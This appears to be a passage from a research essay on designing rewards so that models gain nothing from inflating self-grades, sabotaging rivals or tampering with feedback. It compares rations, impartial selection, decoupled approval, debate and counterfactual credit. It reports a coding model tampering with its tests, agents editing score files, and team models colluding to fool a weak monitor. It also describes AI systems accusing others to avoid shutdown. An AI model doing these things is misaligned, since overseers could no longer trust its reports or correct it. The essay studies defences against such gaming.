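(The true value can't exceed 1, so the figures above 1 reflect sampling error.) Inflation in self-evaluation tends to be systematic. A model that overrates long or confident answers does so on every problem, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A reward for the model's own confidence scored 0.90 on the same measure, compared with 0.997 for majority voting.

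Even so, training with the answer key worked better. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on 500 maths problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 24 percentage points with majority voting and 26 with the answer key. But when they took the most common answer from 64 attempts, accuracy rose from 74.7 percent to only 77.2 percent with majority voting, compared with 84.5 percent with the answer key. Majority voting therefore mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently.

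Inflation in this set-up is the gap between the majority-vote reward and the true accuracy. It grew from 0.09 to 0.15 over those 20 steps, but stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 with the answer key. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their runs ended long before the point where Rahman and colleagues saw a collapse, so both results can be right. Majority voting can move training in the right direction at first while a small shared error builds up.

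### No way back from unanimity

Once every sample gives the same answer, the update is zero, as it is when every self-grade is perfect. A single different answer is then penalized as heavily as a single honest grade was, even if it is the only correct answer in its group.

Absolute reward would not solve the problem either, because without normalization the program would still reward every 0. A penalty for drifting from the starting model could restore some variety, but Rahman and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.001 and the model still collapsed.

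Replacing the vote with an answer key helps only if the model still gives some correct answers. If every sample's answer is 0 and the right answer is 68.4, every sample gets zero reward, and the advantages are zero again. If one output in a thousand is still correct, about 0.8 percent of groups of eight contain one, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. That may be enough for the model to relearn correct answers, since the coding model that learned to tamper with its tests started from attempts in only 0.09 percent of its solutions.

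## Designs under which inflation no longer pays

Under mean subtraction, GRPO or ranks, an output that overstates its quality gains reward at the expense of the rest of its group, with no penalty. Some designs change this by deducting reward for claiming a high grade, and others by making an output's reward independent of its own report. Proper scoring rules already reward honest probabilities when these can be checked against outcomes, so the harder cases are grades that nobody checks and claims that sway a judge.

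### Rationing the top grade

Suppose a model writes ten summaries and grades each one 0 or 1 in a single report. Five have a quality of 0.8 and five have a quality of 0.4, as measured by readers. The developers publish the summaries graded 1 and discard the rest. The model's reward is the total quality of the published summaries.

If the model can give the top grade of 1 as often as it likes, it does best by giving it to every summary, which earns 6.0, while honest grading earns 4.0. If it must give exactly five 1s, honest grading still earns 4.0, but giving a 1 to a poor summary means taking it from a good one, which lowers the total to 3.6. The model can still rank its summaries under this quota, but it can't raise the grades of all of them at once.

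The ration works only if the reward depends on the readers' ratings. If the reward were the sum of the grades, it would be 5 no matter which summaries got the 1s. The model would then have no reason to inflate, but also no reason to give the 1s to the right summaries.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a general result of this kind. In one of their examples, two people choose between two options, and each has either a weak or a strong preference. They want to follow the stronger preference when they disagree, but if asked, both will say "strong". With two such decisions, each person can instead mark one as more important, so exaggerating about one means giving way on the other.

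In the general version, $K$ independent copies of a decision are linked, and each agent must report each type of preference as often as it is expected to occur. The decisions then follow the reports as if they were true. For large $K$, agents gain nothing by lying more than the ration forces them to. An agent that reports this way gets close to its intended payoff whatever the others do, and every equilibrium leads to nearly the same payoffs.

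A fixed quota of grades forces some lies because the number of good summaries varies. If each summary has an independent 50 percent chance of being good, a model that must give out five 1s in ten has to misgrade 1.2 summaries on average. With 100 summaries and 50 top grades it has to misgrade about 4, and with 1,000 about 13. The misgraded share falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of summaries, from 12 percent to 4 percent to 1.3 percent. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel's *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein* (2022) loosened one bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still approaches zero as $K$ grows.

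The theorem requires the designer to know how often each type occurs. If the model improves until eight of its ten summaries are good, it still has to mark three good ones down, so its grades don't reveal the improvement. The decision rule must also be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make some agents better off without hurting anyone. Efficiency stops an agent from gaining by swapping its reports. If a model somehow earned more from publishing its bad summaries, it would give them the top grades, and the ration wouldn't prevent it.

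Under a ration, a model that claims a 1 for one summary has to give up a 1 for another in the same report. GRPO is a little like a ration because the advantages in a group sum to zero, but claiming a 1 for one summary there lowers the reward for the other summaries in the group. To use a ration in training, developers would therefore have the model grade all ten summaries in one output and give that output one reward. A ration compares an agent's work only with its own other work, so it doesn't require a rival.

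### Authors who rank their own papers

Machine learning conferences have tried a similar design with people. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021) introduced the Isotonic Mechanism, in which an author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst, and the conference adjusts the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that ranking. If three papers score 6, 8 and 4 and the author ranks them in that order, the first two scores contradict the ranking, so the mechanism averages them and the scores become 7, 7 and 4. The adjustment leaves the total at 18, so no ranking can raise the author's average.

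An author can still gain from a false ranking. Suppose two papers score 8 and 4, which matches their quality. Reversing their order turns both scores into 6. If the conference accepts papers above 7, the author loses an acceptance, but if it accepts papers above 5.5, both papers get in instead of one. The proof that honest ranking is best for the author rules this out by assuming that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the one before. It also assumes that the errors in the review scores follow the same pattern for every paper. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) applies the method to awards, where the assumption about the value of points is more plausible because only the highest scores matter.

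An author can also cheat without lying by submitting an extra, weak paper and truthfully ranking it last, because a paper ranked last can raise the other papers' scores but never lower them. If reviewers happen to give the weak paper a 6 and a better paper a 5, the rule raises the better paper to 5.5.

From 2023 to 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran pilots in which authors ranked their own submissions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) analyses 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 submissions. Authors' rankings predicted later citations better than the review scores did. For 2026, ICML adopted the rankings to flag papers whose review scores conflict strongly with their authors' order.

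The 2023 system allowed ties, and some authors avoided choosing by ranking all their papers first. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) excluded 60 such authors. They may have been inflating, or they may have found the papers equally good, but either way, allowing ties removes the limit on how many papers an author can rank first.

### Forced distributions of other people's ratings

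Firms have long limited how many of each rating supervisors can give. General Electric, for example, required each supervisor to name the top 20 percent and bottom 10 percent of the team every year. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, tests such a rule in the laboratory.

Each group had one supervisor and three workers, who counted the sevens in blocks of random digits. After every round the supervisor saw each worker's output and rated each worker from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings earned workers bonuses of €10, €7.50, €5, €2.50 and nothing, respectively. The supervisor didn't pay for these bonuses but earned 30 cents for every point the workers scored. In half the groups the supervisor could rate freely. In the others, one worker had to get a 1 or 2, one a 3, and one a 4 or 5.

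Supervisors who rated freely gave a 1 or 2 in 82 percent of cases, and even the worst performer in the group got one of those ratings about 60 percent of the time. The forced distribution raised output by about 5 to 6 percent in the first eight rounds and by about 9 percent in groups that continued under the same rule for eight more. Generous ratings may have reduced output. Berger, whose dissertation includes the full study, reports that when supervisors rated freely, workers who weren't the best in their group but still got a 1 produced less in the next round than similar workers who got a 2.

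The result was less encouraging in an extension where groups switched to the forced distribution after eight rounds of free rating. Output in these groups, whose workers had got used to better grades, rose for two rounds and then fell slightly below that of groups that kept the free system.

The other extension let workers block a colleague's screen for 20 seconds by giving up 3 seconds of their own time. Workers did this about twice as often under the forced distribution. Group output averaged 33 points, compared with 51 under free rating, a loss several times larger than the earlier gain. The sabotage was anonymous and took one click, so it was easier than in most offices.

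The side effects of a ration therefore depend on whose work it covers. An author who ranks three of their own papers can disadvantage only those papers, but when a supervisor ranks three workers, each worker can move up by getting another ranked lower. Berger's supervisors also weren't rating themselves, so the experiment shows what happens when a rule stops a generous judge from inflating ratings, not how people behave when they have to ration praise for their own work.

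### Keeping a report out of the reporter's own standing

A simpler idea is to discard self-grades and count only the grades agents receive from their peers. This removes the direct gain from inflating a self-grade, but it can rank agents wrongly when some graders are more generous than others. Suppose Ann gives herself 0.9 and Ben 0.8, while Ben gives Ann 0.6 and himself 0.5. Both think Ann's work is better, but without the self-grades Ann gets 0.6 and Ben gets 0.8, so Ben wins. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) cites proofs that some problem of this sort is hard to avoid once self-evaluations are excluded.

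Graders can still gain by marking rivals down, too, as the students with the envelopes did. If Ben and Carl are tied for a prize and one of Ben's nominations comes from Carl, Carl can win by withdrawing it. A mechanism is impartial if nothing an agent reports can change that agent's own chance of winning.

The simplest impartial mechanism splits the agents into two groups at random. Agents nominate only members of the other group, and a coin toss decides which group the winner comes from. An agent's nominations affect who might win in the other group, but not whether the agent wins.

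Impartiality reduces accuracy, which researchers measure as the winner's expected number of nominations divided by the number for the most nominated agent. In the two-group mechanism, each nomination has a one-in-two chance of crossing between the groups, which it must do to count. The most nominated agent also has a one-in-two chance of being in the group that supplies the winner, so the mechanism guarantees a ratio of only 1/4. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) shows that with $k$ groups the guarantee rises to $(k-1)/2k$, which is 3/8 for four groups and approaches 1/2 as $k$ grows.

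No impartial mechanism can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the maximum if agents may nominate nobody. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only candidates and nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ann, wins no more than half the time. If Ann withdraws her nomination of Ben, her own chance of winning can't change, because the mechanism is impartial. She is then the only candidate with a nomination, but she still wins at most half the time.

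These figures describe the worst case, and extra information can improve them. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) adds an outside guess about who should win, for example from a language model that isn't a candidate. If every agent makes exactly one nomination, the mechanism always picks the most nominated agent when the guess is right, and guarantees half the maximum number of nominations when it is wrong. The best earlier mechanisms guaranteed about two thirds without a guess. One proposed application is AI systems that vote on which of them is misaligned, where a system at risk of being shut down has a reason to accuse another.

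Impartiality makes agents indifferent to what they report, so they may still be dishonest. An agent whose report can't affect its own prize loses nothing by naming a friend instead of telling the truth. Two agents in different groups can also trade nominations, because each can improve the other's chance. Olckers and Walsh describe a field experiment in India in which entrepreneurs favoured family and friends when their reports helped to decide who got business grants.

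### Judging an action that the agent didn't take

Some agents can alter the feedback itself, for instance by editing the file that stores their scores. Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval for this case in 2020. At each step the program samples two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, $u$, while a supervisor judges the other, $q$, as a proposal. The update then makes $q$ more or less likely and does not use $u$.

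Suppose the honest judgment is $r(q)$ and the action carried out adds a false amount $t(u)$ to it. With $s_q$ as the direction that makes $q$ more likely, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r(q)+t(u))\,s_q] = \mathbb{E}[r(q)\,s_q] + \mathbb{E}[t(u)]\;\mathbb{E}[s_q] = \mathbb{E}[r(q)\,s_q]$$

The false amount drops out because $u$ and $q$ are independent and $s_q$ averages zero. Mean subtraction removed the other outputs' rewards from the update for the same reason, but it left in each output's own inflated grade, whereas this design removes the agent's own tampering. Tampering that overwrites the judgment with a perfect score does only a little more harm. If a fifth of the actions carried out do this, the expected update shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction.

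Decoupling does all of this without comparing agents. It also removes the reward for sabotage, because an agent gets no credit for taking an action that damages another's score. But the supervisor still has to read the agent's proposal, which can mislead it, like the convincing wrong answers in Zhou's experiments. Decoupling also fails if tampering permanently changes the supervisor so that it starts to approve proposals to tamper.

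### Opponents who aren't rivals

A contest can also be designed so that entrants gain nothing by harming an opponent. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in which people submit programs that play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Suppose a program can sometimes take 100 points from its opponent, unseen and without losing any points itself. If prizes depend on rank, doing this helps the program, and would still help if it lost a few points in the process.

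Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group, but the organizers rank it only against programs in its own, so it never plays against a rival. This gives the organizers less information about each entrant. With 40 programs, each one meets 20 opponents instead of 39. The protection also disappears if outsiders combine the two lists and treat the overall top scorer as the real winner, so organizers may have to publish less detail about the scores.

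The same split could help when a judge reads several model answers together and scores each one. Each answer would appear alongside answers from the other group, but the program would calculate its advantage within its own group. A remark that lowers the scores of the answers beside it would then not raise its own answer's advantage. The split doesn't help if the judge only picks the better of two answers, because making the other answer look worse helps an answer win. In either case, it doesn't discourage self-praise, because an answer still benefits from being rated higher.

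### Scoring two predictors against each other

Most of these designs either don't use comparison or have problems because of it, but one proposal for AI systems that give advice relies on it. A decision maker asks for a prediction of what would happen under each possible action, then takes the action that looks best. Only the prediction for that action can be checked, so a predictor can gain by steering the choice.

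Suppose action 1 leads to a good outcome a third of the time and action 2 half the time. A single predictor earns the logarithmic score. If it reports honestly, the decision maker takes action 2 and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely says that action 2 works only a quarter of the time, the decision maker takes action 1, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.64 because action 1's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, because action 2 is never taken.

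The proposal uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. With more than two, it subtracts the leave-one-out baseline instead. If the two disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more optimistic one. When both are honest, each has an expected reward of zero whichever action is taken, so neither has an incentive to influence the choice. If one understates the value of action 2, the decision maker believes the other and takes action 2, and the dishonest predictor's expected reward is −0.14. If both understate it, either can gain 0.14 by reporting honestly.

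Overselling also fails. A predictor that gives action 1 a 60 percent chance gets it chosen, but then scores about 0.14 less than its honest rival on the result. The design needs both of its parts. Subtracting the rival's score removes a predictor's incentive to influence which action is taken, and the proper scoring rule penalizes the false forecast.

The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. If one is better informed about some action, it gains when the decision maker chooses that action. Suppose two systems predict how much a user will like a film, and one of them always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other can then gain by steering the user towards that film. The hope is that training both predictors together will keep them about equally good, but this hadn't been tested when the design was proposed.

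Critics of the proposal asked whether the contest is needed. One predictor could recommend an action and be rewarded for how well things turn out, while a second states the probabilities and is scored with a proper scoring rule. This works even if the two have different information. The proposers replied that their scheme never requires people to put a number on what they want, which is hard to do safely. The critics answered that rating one outcome after it has happened is easier than comparing large sets of predictions beforehand, and that predictors might learn to make those sets look attractive.

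### Rivals who can expose a false claim

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. A model that exaggerates then faces an opponent with a reason to point this out. Whether this removes the incentive to exaggerate depends on the penalty for being exposed. Suppose an agent claims 0.9 for work worth 0.4, and the opponent's objection convinces the judge with probability $c$. If the judge only corrects the grade to 0.4, the expected gain from exaggerating is $0.5(1-c)$, which shrinks as judges improve but stays positive unless the objection always succeeds. If the judge also deducts a further 0.3, exaggerating lowers the expected grade once $c$ exceeds 0.625. A debate with one winner already includes such a penalty, because the exposed side loses.

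Experiments on debate usually compare it with a single advocate who argues unopposed for one answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that weaker models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing an advocate assigned a random side. When advocates could choose their side, which is closer to a model defending its own work, judges also accepted wrong answers less often in debate. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on other tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate had a similar advantage over a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19.

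These results support the idea that an opponent makes false claims less persuasive. They are weaker evidence about incentives, because Kenton and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win. Training might teach a model to make better objections, or to make false ones that sound good.

Having several models in the conversation isn't enough if their interests aren't opposed. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park trained teams of three models that discussed coding problems and shared a reward. The monitor gave one team 0.8 out of 1 for code that failed its tests, and praised the team for improving the code "through discussion and peer review". The teammates had no reason to point out the failure, and their discussion made the work look better.

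### Credit for what one agent changes

Park's main question was how to divide a shared reward. The team members were copies of Llama-3.1-8B with separate adjustable parameters, and the monitor was the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which read the conversation and the code but never saw the tests. Under joint credit, every member got the monitor's full score. Under direct grades, the monitor also scored each member separately. Under counterfactual credit, member $i$ got

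$$r_i = r - \tilde r^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the monitor's score and $\tilde r^{(i)}$ is the score after the program replaces only that member's contribution with a new sample. The table shows results on 50 new problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five runs. Overpayment is the monitor's score minus the share of problems that passed the tests.

| Credit rule | Passed the tests | Monitor's score | Overpayment (± standard error) |
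|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, joint credit | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, direct grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The gap between counterfactual credit and direct grades is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between counterfactual credit and the single agent is much less certain. All four conditions used GRPO, so group normalization can't explain the differences between them. It also didn't prevent excess reward of 0.25 in two of the conditions.

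It's less clear why counterfactual credit should help. A persuasive but false remark raises the monitor's score, and replacing the remark lowers it, so the member who made it still gets the credit. If the subtracted score, computed with the remark replaced, didn't depend on what member $i$ wrote, it would drop out of the expected update, just as a rival's score does. In a conversation, it depends somewhat on what member $i$ wrote, because the other members' replies stay in place.

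Park's description of the update suggests another explanation. The credit multiplies the group-normalized advantage instead of replacing it. When a team scores below its group's average and one member made things worse, the advantage and the credit are both negative, so their product is positive and the update reinforces the bad contribution. Counterfactual credit may therefore have trained the team less consistently to score well with the monitor, which would fit its lower monitor score. Using the counterfactual score as the reward, or training the other teams less strongly, could separate these explanations.

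### The designs compared

| Design | Inflation | Sabotage | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ration on an agent's own grades | Can't raise the overall level; honest order needs an outside reward for quality | No gain, since no rival's grade is involved | Gains vanish over many independent items |
| Forced distribution across workers | Stops a supervisor from rating everyone highly | Pays, and did great damage where it was easy | Workers can still agree to slack |
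| Impartial selection | Own report can't help the reporter | Marking rivals down gains nothing | Agents can trade nominations |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering earns no credit, but a persuasive proposal can | Harmful actions earn no credit | Not addressed |
| Two-group tournament | Still pays | No gain, unless winning itself means lowering the opponent | Easier between groups, whose members aren't rivals |
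| Two predictors with opposed scores | Doesn't pay if both know the same probabilities | Misleading the other predictor pays | No joint gain in score, because the scores sum to zero |
| Debate | Pays less when the judge recognizes true objections | False objections pay if the judge believes them | Agreeing to stay silent can pay unless only one side can win |
| Counterfactual credit | Much lower in one small experiment, for unclear reasons | No gain from lowering the team's score | Fooling the monitor together still pays |
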